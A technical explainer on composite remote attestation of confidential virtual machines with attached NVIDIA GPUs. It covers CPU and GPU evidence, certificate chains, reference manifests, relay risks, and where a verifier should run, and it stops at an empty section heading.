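# Composite attestation of a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs

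## What has to be proved about a confidential VM and its GPU?

Composite attestation remotely checks a computer whose protected parts each have their own signed statement, for example a confidential virtual machine (VM) with a graphics processor (GPU) attached. The CPU maker's hardware signs a statement about the VM, and the GPU signs one about itself. A remote party then uses both statements to decide whether to send a secret, such as the weights of a trained AI model.

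Confidential VMs are meant to protect data while it is being processed on rented hardware. Disk and network encryption protect data at rest and in transit, but a program has to compute on plaintext, and on an ordinary cloud server the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) can read and write all of a VM's memory and registers. Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's technology of that name, calls these controls administrative rather than cryptographic. They rely on the operator's promise not to look at the data, because the hardware still allows access.

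A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that option by isolating an area in hardware so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents through software. A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs wholly inside a CPU's TEE. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work with two such CPU technologies, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Both are designed on the worst-case assumption that the host, meaning the server's own software including the hypervisor, is an adversary.

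A company has trained a model and wants to run it on a server it does not own, so it rents a confidential VM with one NVIDIA GPU. The encrypted weights are on the server's disk, and the company, the model owner, holds the decryption key. The owner cannot take the key back once it has sent it, so it must check the VM and GPU before sending it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, describes nearly the same case in its general architecture for remote attestation, in which a service checks a protected environment and then releases either a model or the key to one already stored there.

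### Where the CPU's protection ends

Under SEV-SNP, each VM has its own AES encryption key. The AMD Secure Processor, a small controller on the CPU die with its own firmware, generates the key and loads it into the memory controller, and the hypervisor never holds it. Data is plaintext in the cores and caches and is encrypted when it leaves the package for memory. To protect against tampering, the hardware checks a table whenever the guest (the software inside the VM) accesses private memory. The table records, for each 4 KB page of physical memory, which VM owns it and at what address that VM should see it. The guest either reads back the value it last wrote or gets an exception.

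The boundary follows from where the encryption happens. The cores, caches, memory controller and Secure Processor are inside it, while the memory chips, the memory bus and every device on PCIe (the bus that connects GPUs and other expansion cards) are outside. A device that reads memory on its own does not run as part of the guest, so its requests carry no tag that the memory controller could use to select the guest's key, and the hardware blocks it from private pages. The guest therefore copies outgoing data into a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary shared memory that both the device and the host can access.

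This arrangement is safe enough for a disk or a network card, because the guest encrypts the data first, with disk encryption or TLS, and the device never has to decrypt it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's design, that a GPU's cores do arithmetic on the weights, which must therefore be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. So guest encryption alone is not enough to protect them. The GPU also has to share a key with the guest, decrypt what arrives, and prevent the host from accessing the decrypted data.

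NVIDIA first offered a confidential mode in its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. In this mode, the GPU shields its memory from the host and encrypts its traffic with the VM. In ordinary mode, administrators on the host can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through address windows on PCIe. To measure the difference for the registers, Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, as an attacker on the host might. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values and most of the others returned error codes. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields, about 0.02%, still returned non-zero values. Because NVIDIA does not document its registers, nobody outside the company can tell whether those fields matter.

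The bus between the CPU and GPU needs protection as much as the memory does. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that without confidential mode, an untrusted hypervisor can leak data transferred between the two. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses.

A confidential GPU cannot protect a workload's code and data alone either. Intel (2026) describes a GPU on its own as "not a complete TEE" in the documentation for its attestation service. The code and data start out in the VM, and the driver inside the VM negotiates the encryption keys with the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on server clusters, therefore makes the CPU the trust anchor for attestation.

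### One CPU attestation, step by step

The owner can see none of this from outside, because an unprotected VM could answer network requests just as a protected one does. Attestation provides the evidence. The usual names for its parts come from the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. One round of attestation with SEV-SNP goes as follows.

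1. The verifier, the program or service that checks evidence, sends the guest a nonce, a fresh random value.
2. The guest generates a key pair, keeps the private key in its encrypted memory, and hashes the nonce together with the public key. It hands the hash to the Secure Processor as report data, the 64 bytes of the report that the guest may fill as it likes.
3. The Secure Processor returns a signed report of about 1 KB, which contains the report data, a measurement of the software that the VM started with, the firmware versions and the VM's security policy. This is the evidence. Intel's equivalent goes by the name of quote.
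4. The verifier follows the certificates from the signing key up to AMD's root certificate, of which it should hold its own copy, checks for revoked certificates, and then checks the signature.
5. It compares the contents with reference values, the known good measurements, and with its other requirements: debugging off, firmware no older than a set minimum, and report data equal to the hash it expects.
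6. It issues an attestation result, a signed verdict, to the relying party, which acts on it. In the example the relying party is the owner's key service. The owner may also run the verifier itself.

The measurement deserves a closer look, because it is what "the expected software" means in practice. As the VM starts, the Secure Processor takes in its initial memory page by page and updates a running digest. In simplified form,

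$$D_i = \mathrm{SHA384}(D_{i-1},\ \mathrm{SHA384}(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i)$$

Each value depends on the previous one, so a changed byte, a moved page or a different loading order produces a different final digest. In a typical launch, the digest covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk, the kernel command line and the starting state of the CPU. It does not cover anything the guest loads later from disk or network, unless the measured software checks it. The owner has to compute the expected digest from its own build, and a stray timestamp in one binary is enough to make the two digests differ.

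The report data contains a nonce and the hash of a public key. The nonce shows that the Secure Processor signed the report after the verifier's request, which rules out replay of an old report. The hash ties the report to a key that the guest controls, so the owner can encrypt a secret to that key and expect only this guest to decrypt it.

An attestation report has limits that carry over to everything built on it. The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws, and it describes the VM only at launch, so it can't show whether someone broke in later. The signature can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret. Asad and colleagues report that researchers chained firmware vulnerabilities on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, extracted the secret from which the signing keys derive, and could then forge reports. AMD patched the flaw that gave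 the researchers initial access.

### The four facts the owner needs

For the whole server, CPU and GPU together, the owner needs to know four things before it releases the key:

1. The VM is genuine and runs the expected software.
2. The GPU is genuine and its firmware is acceptable.
3. The GPU is in confidential mode.
4. This VM sends its data to that GPU and to no other.

The CPU report settles the first, within the limits just described. A PCIe device such as a GPU has to produce its own signed evidence, from hardware that its firmware cannot falsify. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, points out that on a classic PCI bus the main system could directly access and measure every attached card's memory. PCIe works more like a network, and a card's changeable firmware can present whatever picture the main system expects to see. NVIDIA's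 GPUs produce the signed evidence needed. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a relying party can use the GPU's report to confirm that NVIDIA made the GPU and that it runs in confidential mode, and can compare the reported measurements with known good ones.

Genuine firmware is not necessarily acceptable. The GPU only starts firmware with a valid signature, but the signature alone does not distinguish a current version from an old one with a known vulnerability.

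The mode needs its own proof because a genuine GPU can run without protection. NVIDIA gives the H100 three settings: confidential computing off, on, and a developer-tools setting that follows the same workflow as "on" but disables the security protections and runs the performance counters. Commands from the hypervisor host switch between them, so the party that the owner distrusts controls the setting. Gu and colleagues stress that confidential mode requires no changes to applications. A program may therefore run normally on a GPU in the wrong mode.

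Vendors' lists of requirements only partly match these four facts. Red Hat names four conditions for bringing a GPU inside the CPU's trust boundary: the GPU must support confidential computing, it must start in confidential mode, its communication with the CPU's TEE must be secure, and someone must attest it before use. This checklist is sound for whoever sets up the server, but a remote owner must also check that the attested GPU is the one at the other end of the secure channel.

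### What the host may do

How hard these facts are to establish depends on the powers of the adversary. Gu and colleagues set out the threat model for NVIDIA's system, which takes over the assumptions of TDX and SEV-SNP and extends them. On the CPU side the adversary may have physical or remote access to the machine and may control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the peripheral devices. With a GPU attached it may also

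- watch and manipulate the traffic between CPU and GPU,
- change the GPU's configuration, from the host or through the server's separate management controller,
- flash the GPU's firmware,
- reassign GPUs from one confidential VM to another,
- detach and reattach them, or physically pull them out of the server.

An adversary who can remove a card can also install another, although the published list does not name replacement separately. The rented server may therefore have a different GPU on Tuesday than it had on Monday, or the same GPU in a different mode or running different firmware.

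The threat model excludes two kinds of attack. The first is denial of service, because whoever controls the host can always switch the machine off, and no attestation prevents that. The owner loses the service, but its weights stay confidential. The second is invasive work on the chips, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside or the memory beside the GPU die. Gu and colleagues judge this technically difficult and likely to destroy the silicon.

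Physical attacks on the CPU side deserve more caution. Asad and colleagues also treat memory-bus taps as outside SEV-SNP's threat model, but researchers have demonstrated practical attacks of this kind. The weights pass through the VM's memory on their way to the GPU, so the combined system protects their owner against a determined technician no better than the weaker of its two halves.

The VM also matters more than the GPU because it holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the VM doesn't need to attack the GPU, so attesting the GPU alone doesn't protect the code and data.

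### Why two valid reports are not enough

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party verifies a confidential VM and its GPU using a TDX quote together with an NVIDIA GPU report. Suppose the owner checks each one carefully.

Suppose further that the operator has two servers. The first runs a genuine confidential VM with the expected software, but the GPU attached to the VM is in ordinary mode. The second has a genuine H100 in confidential mode with current firmware. The owner asks for evidence and sends a nonce. The operator returns the CPU report from the first server and the GPU report from the second. Both reports are true, with valid signatures, measurements that match the reference values, and the right nonce. If the owner releases the key and the software in the VM does no check of its own, the weights end up in GPU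 memory that the host can read.

Using the same nonce in both reports does not show that the VM and GPU are connected. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, a matching nonce shows the verifier that a report was signed after the nonce was created. It does not show where the report was signed. The other contents of the reports do not connect the two either. The AMD report can identify the CPU chip, but it has no field for the identity of an attached GPU. The GPU report, as Gu and colleagues describe it, holds hashes of firmware and configuration along with identifiers for the driver and firmware versions, none of which names a VM. Separate reports can thus establish at most that a good VM exists and that a good GPU in confidential mode exists, not that the two are connected. Security engineers use the term "relay" for presenting genuine evidence from another machine as if it were local.

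The scenario fits how real services collect evidence. Intel's composite attestation gathers CPU and GPU evidence independently and sends the evidence to two verifiers, its own and NVIDIA's, and the documentation allows for a GPU server that is "local or remote". This split is hard to avoid. In another IETF draft, *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that one data centre server often has separate attesting environments for its CPU and its GPU, and that a single verifier may lack the reference values or the expertise to judge both.

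The standards take account of this gap. Birkholz and colleagues require a secure association between evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick a verifier into accepting claims from a different, possibly more trustworthy environment. For a device with several attesting parts, they make one part the lead attester. In their example of a large network router, the main slot collects evidence from the other slots and adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole. Richardson and colleagues say a verifier should check that each component is properly connected to the lead attester and that the number of components is right. In their example of a car whose wheels attest separately, good reports from all four wheels are not enough, because the verifier also needs evidence that every wheel is on the car.

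In the rented server, the confidential VM is the natural lead attester, and Red Hat's system treats the CPU evidence as primary and the GPU evidence as additional. But the Secure Processor, which signs for the VM, measures the VM's starting memory and cannot identify the GPU at the other end of the bounce buffer. To establish the pairing reliably, either the measured software inside the VM must check the GPU and commit to the result through the report data, or the platform itself must control the connection. The second approach is the purpose of TDISP, a PCIe standard for placing a device inside a confidential VM's trust boundary.

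## How does a GPU produce its evidence, and what does it say?

Every check of a GPU starts with a report that the GPU signs. How much the report proves depends on where the signing key comes from, which firmware is running when the GPU signs, and what the signed fields cover. NVIDIA documents these only in outline. Most of the public detail comes from Gu and colleagues, who worked it out from the outside on H100 GPUs.

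Gu and colleagues could not watch the GPU's firmware run because it is closed. But NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver and of nvTrust, an earlier set of attestation tools for the guest, so they intercepted functions in both, recorded how the driver starts the GPU's internal processors, and captured the certificates and reports that came back. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than its white papers but use broad legal wording. Their account of what passes between the driver and the GPU is well grounded, but they had to infer what happens inside the chip, and their sources conflict in a few places.

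### From power-on to running firmware

Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, an H100 has several small processors for control and security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU and communicates with the driver. Based on the patents, another security controller, SEC2, appears to switch the GPU into confidential mode and produce the report. According to an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum, an external security chip boots first if the board has one, followed by the FSP, the GSP and then SEC2. Gu and colleagues describe the steps up to the GSP as follows.

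1. The FSP's boot ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon, checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. If the board has the external chip, a Microchip controller, that chip checks the same firmware as well.
2. The NVIDIA driver in the VM unpacks two firmware images for the GSP, a first stage and the main resource manager, and places them in unprotected system memory.
3. The driver sends the FSP the address of the first stage, together with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
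4. The FSP copies the first stage, verifies the signature and lets it run.
5. The first stage copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it. The GSP can then negotiate session keys with the driver.

The host can overwrite the firmware images while they are in unprotected memory, but it gains nothing by doing so. It cannot produce NVIDIA's signature, and changes made after the FSP has copied the images have no effect. According to an early NVIDIA white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the hardware blocks changes to the firmware from the time it loads until the next reset.

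Some of the GPU's firmware comes from flash memory on the card and some from the driver package inside the VM, so a verifier needs two sets of reference values for one GPU.

### Two keys and five certificates

NVIDIA gives each GPU a device identity key, a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair, during manufacturing. Nertney writes that the company burns the private key into fuses on the chip, keeps the public key, and destroys every other copy of the private key. Customers can't confirm that the copies were destroyed, so they have to trust NVIDIA's factory for the GPU's identity, just as they trust AMD or Intel for the CPU's.

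The identity key does not sign reports. It signs a certificate for another key, the attestation key, which the GPU computes at each full chip reset:

$$\text{attestation key} = f(\text{fused secret},\ \text{firmware measurements})$$

Neither Nertney nor Gu and colleagues specify the function $f$ or its exact input measurements. The calculation is deterministic, so the same chip with the same firmware derives the same key after every reset. Changing the measured firmware changes the key. Suppose an attacker extracts the attestation key through a firmware flaw that NVIDIA then fixes. The stolen key can't sign for a GPU with the fixed version, provided the fix changes the measured firmware and the fused secret has stayed hidden. The attestation key's certificate contains a firmware identifier, which lets the verifier detect a mismatch. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the reference list for its attestation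 results, includes a check that this identifier matches the report.

A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA:

root → model → provisioner → device identity → attestation

The GPU supplies the device identity and attestation certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier can accept certificates from a driver it doesn't yet trust because a forged certificate in the middle of the chain fails the signature check. However, the root certificate signs itself, so a malicious driver could invent a root and build a whole false chain on it. The verifier therefore discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy. It also checks with NVIDIA's online status service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

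It is less clear which processor on the chip signs the report. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's patents assign attestation to SEC2 and give only SEC2 access to the identity key. However, a 2023 NVIDIA conference talk assigned attestation to the FSP, and the device identity certificate corresponds to the boot ROM of the GSP. Gu and colleagues conclude that the difference does not matter for security, since all these processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for an owner deciding whether to accept a report, but a researcher who wants to know which firmware bug could expose the key would still need to know which processor signs.

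### Requesting a report

A program in the guest requests the GPU's evidence by passing a nonce to NVIDIA's management library, which forwards the request to the driver. Intel's software uses a 32-byte nonce, and Nertney sets a minimum of 128 bits. The driver then asks the GPU for signed measurements using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard by which a device proves its identity, reports measurements and sets up an encrypted session. The program gets back the certificate chain and the report.

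The report has 64 measurement records. Each one contains a code for the type of measurement, a size, and a hash of one measured item, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report then has a block that the SPDM standard calls opaque because each vendor defines its format. NVIDIA's block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware in the card's flash memory. The attestation key signs the report, which also includes the nonce.

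The guest can get the report only through the driver, but the driver can't alter it without invalidating the signature. The driver can withhold the report, but then the owner doesn't release the key.

### Comparing the records with NVIDIA's manifests

NVIDIA publishes the reference values for these records in signed lists called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for each driver version and one for each VBIOS version. The verifier reads the two versions from the opaque block and downloads the matching manifests. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which the verifier again completes with a local root certificate before checking the manifest's signature.

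The verifier then merges the two lists. If $m_i$ is the hash in record $i$ and $A_i$ is the set of values that the manifests allow at that position, the GPU passes when

$$m_i \in A_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ with an active reference value}$$

A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. The two manifests must not both have an active value at the same position, because it would be unclear which one the verifier should apply. NVIDIA lists this as a separate check.

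A successful comparison, like the firmware's signature, doesn't rule out an old version with a known flaw. The verifier chooses the manifests by the versions in the report, so it compares a GPU that has a two-year-old VBIOS with the manifest for that VBIOS, and the values match. NVIDIA can retire an old version by revoking the manifest's certificate, after which its verification service rejects the report. An owner who doesn't want to wait for that has to set their own minimum versions.

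The driver manifest also has a misleading name. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the manifest check still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver. According to the reply, the driver measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The security company CENSUS reached the same conclusion after testing H100 GPUs with Intel TDX on Google Cloud. Its paper *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) says the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the driver-loaded firmware.

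This gap matters because a malicious driver could leak the keys it negotiates with the GPU. Only the CPU's evidence can rule that out, and only if the driver is in the measured ramdisk or the measured software checks the disk the driver is loaded from. For example, the Linux feature dm-verity checks every block it reads from a disk against a known hash.

### The claims for one GPU

Most relying parties never see the raw report. They receive a token in which a verifier has turned the report and the results of its own checks into named claims. Intel's documentation includes a sample token for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. The main claims for the first GPU are these:

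| Claim | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel` | GB100 | Model of the chip |
| `ueid` | a 48-digit number | Unique identifier of this GPU |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | State of the GPU's debug facilities |
| `secboot` | true | Secure boot is on |
| `eat_nonce` | 32 bytes in hexadecimal | Nonce for this attestation |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | true | The report contains the nonce that the requester supplied |
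| `measres` | success | The records match the manifests |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | 590.48.01 | Driver version |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | 97.00.D9.00.35 | VBIOS version |

The second GPU in the sample has the same nonce and versions as the first but a different `ueid`, which shows that the token describes two separate chips. A minimum-version rule should use the version claims, since `measres` alone does not enforce a minimum version.

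Other claims describe the certificates. The certificate chains for the two manifests expire in October and December 2027. The GPU's own chain has an expiry date of 31 December 9999, which by convention means that it never expires, so NVIDIA has to revoke the GPU's certificate if a key leaks. NVIDIA can also revoke a certificate temporarily by putting it on hold, in which case the token contains a warning.

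NVIDIA's published definitions list the claim that checks the GPU's architecture as true for the Ampere and Hopper generations, but Intel's sample has the value "true" for Blackwell. NVIDIA most likely extended the check without updating the text, so anyone who writes a policy from the definitions should test it against real tokens.

### What the report leaves out

The report does not identify the VM, the CPU, the process running on the GPU, or the model in its memory. The `ueid` identifies the chip, but an owner who has never seen that chip before cannot tell from it which server the chip is in. NVIDIA's only claim that refers to other hardware is an optional list of identifiers for the switches that connect GPUs to each other.

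The report also does not show whether anyone has acted on an earlier check. In confidential mode, the GPU does not accept work until software in the VM, or an administrator, sets it to a "ready" state. NVIDIA leaves this as a manual step after attestation, and its operations guide says the driver sets the state to track whether the system has passed. CENSUS found no record of this state in the report. A remote owner therefore has to learn from the measured software in the VM whether the VM checked its GPU before using it.

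The measurements are hard to interpret because NVIDIA's manifests give the records generic names such as "Measurement_1". An outsider can see that record 12 matches, but not what it measures. If a record doesn't match, the owner can't tell whether the cause is a harmless setting or altered security firmware.

An IETF draft by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA now names some of the GPU's measurements. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a common token format for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their sample token groups a Blackwell GPU's measurements under labels for the FSP, the hardware configuration, the fuses and the firmware microcode. It lists separately the groups that match a manifest, those that conflict with one, and those with no entry in the manifests.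 The fuses and the microcode have no entry, yet the GPU still receives a positive verdict. The sample evidently doesn't come from a real machine, because its model field decodes to the Hopper chip while its labels belong to Blackwell, but it shows that the format allows a positive verdict even when the verifier had nothing to compare some measurements with.

Little else changes with Blackwell for the owner of a single GPU. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process and the claims as identical to Hopper's. The chip differs internally in at least one way. Gu and colleagues found driver code that lets SEC2 start the GSP on Blackwell, a job that only the FSP does on Hopper. They interpret this as NVIDIA moving early security functions into SEC2, but they experimented on H100s and have not observed a Blackwell GPU boot this way.

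### Does any signed field show the confidential mode?

The owner needs to know that the GPU is in confidential mode. *EnclaveX* treats the GPU's report as confirmation of this, but none of the 31 claims defined for each GPU in the current version of NVIDIA's list gives the mode. The closest is `dbgstat`, which NVIDIA defines only as the state of the debug facilities. NVIDIA does not link it to the developer-tools setting, in which the GPU runs without full protection.

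The mode could still affect the result indirectly, because some of the 64 records are hashes of configuration. If one of these hashes changes with the mode and the manifest allows only the value for confidential mode, `measres` would fail for an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA's public documents do not state that either condition holds. They also do not identify a field in the opaque block that records the mode.

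GPUs can also attest when they are not in confidential mode, so a report with a valid signature does not by itself show that the mode is on. NVIDIA's current attestation software has a separate set of requirements for "general GPU attestation (non-CC)", where CC stands for confidential computing.

A draft by Kostal and colleagues proposes a claim that would come closer, `ear_nvidia_purpose`. It records the context in which the verifier judged the GPU, so that a relying party doesn't mistake a result from a routine infrastructure check for one from a confidential VM. Its value in their sample is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", which fits a GPU in confidential mode that exchanges encrypted data through shared memory. But the draft separates this claim from those the verifier copies from the GPU's evidence, and doesn't specify which signed field, if any, the verifier should derive it from. The draft is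 still a proposal, and NVIDIA's current list doesn't include the claim.

For now, careful users check the mode separately. CENSUS used a small server inside the confidential VM to check that confidential computing was on, that the GPU was not in development mode, and that it was in the ready state before requesting the GPU's report. The remote client had to rely on that server for these checks, so the CPU's attestation must also cover the server's code. This approach leaves open whether a hostile host could make an unprotected GPU look protected to the software in the VM.

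## Should the GPU be checked inside the VM or by an outside service?

Checking a GPU's report requires only ordinary software and NVIDIA's root certificates and manifests, so almost any computer can do it. The model owner can use a program inside the confidential VM, NVIDIA's hosted Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), or a verifier run by the owner or another company. All three check the report in the same way, but the choice determines who sees the evidence, whose signature the owner relies on, and which outages can prevent the check.

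### Where the verifier can run

NVIDIA supplies an open-source Attestation SDK, the successor to the nvTrust tools, for checking the GPU inside the VM. The command `nvattest attest --device gpu --verifier local` runs the whole check. As Gu and colleagues describe, the program checks the certificates and the GPU's report, downloads the manifests from NVIDIA, and returns the result to the software in the VM, which determines what happens next. The report never leaves the VM, and no outside party signs the result.

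Nertney describes NRAS as the primary way to validate reports. With NRAS, the guest only collects the evidence:

1. NVIDIA's SDK generates a nonce and obtains the signed report from the GPU.
2. It sends the report, certificates and nonce to NRAS over HTTPS.
3. NRAS checks that the nonce is new for this GPU, then makes the same checks as a local verifier.
4. It returns a signed token, which the guest can pass to the owner.

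For the replay check in step 3, NRAS stores each nonce for 24 hours with a hash of the GPU's public key. It keeps this record only in the memory of a single server instance, so another instance could accept the same nonce again. An owner who needs proof of freshness should choose the nonce and compare it with the `eat_nonce` claim in the token.

Another company can also act as the verifier, as Intel does for TDX machines through Intel Trust Authority. This service checks the CPU quote itself but forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. It then verifies the certificate on the token NRAS returns and copies the claims into its own token. In Intel's sample token, the issuer field for each GPU still contains the NRAS address. Intel's signature thus shows that Intel received these claims from NVIDIA, which still evaluates the GPU.

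An owner can instead run its own verifier. NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* gives the example of Trustee, an attestation framework whose service normally runs in a separate, trusted environment. The separation matters because an operator who controlled the verifier's machine could change its results.

| Verifier | Who sees the GPU's report | Who signs the verdict | What the owner must trust besides the hardware |
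|---|---|---|---|
| Program in the guest | The VM | Nobody outside the VM | The guest's software and policy, NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status |
| NRAS | The VM and NVIDIA | NVIDIA | The guest's software, NRAS and its signing key |
| Intel's service, using NRAS | The VM, Intel and NVIDIA | NVIDIA for the GPU, Intel for the whole token | The guest's software and both services |
| The owner's own verifier | The VM and the owner | The owner | The guest's software, the owner's verifier, NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status |

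The guest's software appears in every row because the guest collects the evidence and then decides whether to use the GPU, even when the verifier runs outside the VM.

### Why the CPU has to measure the verifier

The owner can believe a VM's message that its local GPU check succeeded only if the CPU's report matches a software build that contains the verifier and sends the message only after a successful check. Otherwise, a VM that never ran the check could send the same message.

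The measured build also has to include the policy, which lists the conditions the GPU must meet. The short code example in NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* for the H100 uses a policy that requires only that a GPU and its attestation report be available. NVIDIA explains that this policy returns "true" whenever the VM detects an NVIDIA GPU and obtains its measurements properly. A fuller sample in the same guide has 28 conditions, including a valid signature, a matching nonce and matching measurements. Both policies use the same verifier program, so an owner who checks only the program's hash can't tell which policy it applied.

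SEV-SNP and TDX differ in how their attestation can cover the verifier. On SEV-SNP, the verifier must be in the measured initial ramdisk or on a disk that the measured software checks. TDX has one register for the VM's initial contents, usually its firmware, and four more that software can extend during boot and later. CENSUS tested these registers on Google Cloud by building an image that bundled the kernel, initial ramdisk and kernel command line. It could precompute RTMR1, one of the four extendable registers, and match it exactly against the value in the quote. It could also reproduce the firmware measurement with Google's tool, but could not inspect the firmware's full source code.

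Installing the verifier after the measured boot breaks this chain. In NVIDIA's deployment guide, the user starts the VM, downloads the nvTrust repository and installs the verifier with Python's package manager. This works for trying out the hardware. But if a hosting company offers a VM built this way, with the verifier on an ordinary disk that the host can modify, the host can replace the verifier with a script that always reports success. The firmware, kernel and ramdisk haven't changed, so the CPU's report still matches the reference values, and the owner sends its key to a VM whose GPU may be unprotected. Late installation is safe only if measured code first compares the download with a known hash, or records its hash where the CPU's evidence will include it.

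A measured verifier is also useless if the rest of the software doesn't act on its result. A boot script might run the check, write "failed" to a log and start the application anyway. The measurement identifies the script but not the result of the check, so VMs with good and bad GPUs produce the same measurement. To make the result visible, the VM must either stop on failure or commit the result to the CPU's report data.

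### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

In its tests on early-access Google Cloud machines, CENSUS had the guest and an outside service share the work. Intel's combined attestation did not work there at the time because of compatibility problems, so the team chained the CPU and GPU checks itself:

1. A remote client sends a nonce to a server program in the VM.
2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate. It then obtains a TDX quote whose report data contains the nonce and the certificate's hash.
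3. The client verifies the quote, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client connects to the server over HTTPS and confirms that it presents the same certificate.
5. The server checks the GPU's mode and ready state, generates a new nonce, and obtains a token for the GPU from NRAS.
6. The client checks the token against NRAS and its own policy, then uploads the workload through the same server.

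The certificate hash in step 2 ties the HTTPS connection to the VM that the CPU attested. The GPU part depends more on the server. The server chooses the GPU nonce, so the client can't tell from the nonce alone that the token is new. The client must also trust the server's claim that the token describes a GPU attached to this VM. NVIDIA's signature on the token proves neither, so the client needs a measurement of the server program even though an outside service checks the GPU.

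The test machine would have needed further work to meet that standard, because CENSUS installed the drivers and libraries with a script at first boot. In production, dm-verity can cover both the verifier and the driver. Another option CENSUS names is the Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture, which records hashes of files as the system uses them.

### A VM that won't start without a good GPU

COCOON, a system for confidential AI inference with payments over the TON blockchain, checks the GPU inside the VM during boot. According to COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, the host switches the GPU to confidential mode and passes it to a TDX VM. A service in the guest then runs a script before COCOON's startup program. The script generates a nonce, calls NVIDIA's attestation SDK and compares the result with a policy file. The policy covers the GPU's architecture, the report's signature and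 nonce, the certificates and their revocation status, and the firmware measurements. If the check fails, the VM doesn't finish booting.

COCOON does not currently put the GPU result into the certificate that the VM presents to clients. A client can still infer that the GPU passed, because the VM has booted with the measured image, which finishes booting only with an acceptable GPU. The inference holds only if the CPU's measurement covers the script, the policy and the service settings that stop the boot when the GPU fails. If someone could change the service settings so that a failure counted only as a warning, a running VM would no longer be proof that its GPU passed.

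COCOON also describes the check as confirming confidential mode, but its documentation lists no policy field for the mode, so it is still sensible to query the mode separately inside the guest.

Stopping the boot protects the data but reduces availability. An outdated VBIOS alone keeps a COCOON worker from starting, and the operator can get the required version only through NVIDIA's support. The check also happens only once. One reply in *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, recommends designing the check to work while the application is running as well. A guest that repeats the check needs a rule for failures, such as stopping the application and deleting its keys, because the weights are already in memory by then.

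### What a local check still needs from NVIDIA

A local verifier runs the comparison inside the guest, but the data it needs, known as collateral, still comes from NVIDIA. This collateral consists of the manifests and the revocation status of the certificates. If NVIDIA's manifest service or status service does not respond, the check cannot finish.

Intel's service depends on NVIDIA in the same way. It can replace NRAS with a "local" GPU verifier, which Intel Trust Authority runs itself, outside the customer's VM. Intel notes that this verifier still relies on NVIDIA for all manifests and certificate status. Using it removes only the request to NRAS for a verdict. Intel is still changing the verifier's error handling to match that of NRAS, so a customer should test how it behaves when a GPU fails.

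Without the local option, a fault at NRAS means Intel's combined attestation issues no token, even if the CPU quote is good. A long delay can have the same effect, because the nonce may expire before NRAS responds. Intel recommends that client software retry. It also strongly recommends supplying an NRAS API key in production, because without one NVIDIA guarantees no service level and may throttle requests.

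A site with no internet connection has to store the collateral in advance. Nertney mentions local verification for such air-gapped sites but warns that their data on revocation, or on the integrity of the verifier, may be stale. If a site updates its copy every 30 days, a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA revokes just after an update can keep passing for almost a month, because nothing else will make the certificate fail. The site also continues to accept old firmware after NVIDIA revokes the manifest for it.

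Storing the status responses also removes a protection. In an online check, the verifier puts a nonce in its status request and confirms that the reply contains it. A stored reply can't match a new nonce, so an offline verifier has to skip this test. A hostile host that controls the stored files can't forge NVIDIA's signature, but it can keep supplying a reply from before a revocation. The guest should therefore reject replies older than a set maximum age, which requires a clock that the host can't turn back.

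### What the ready state does

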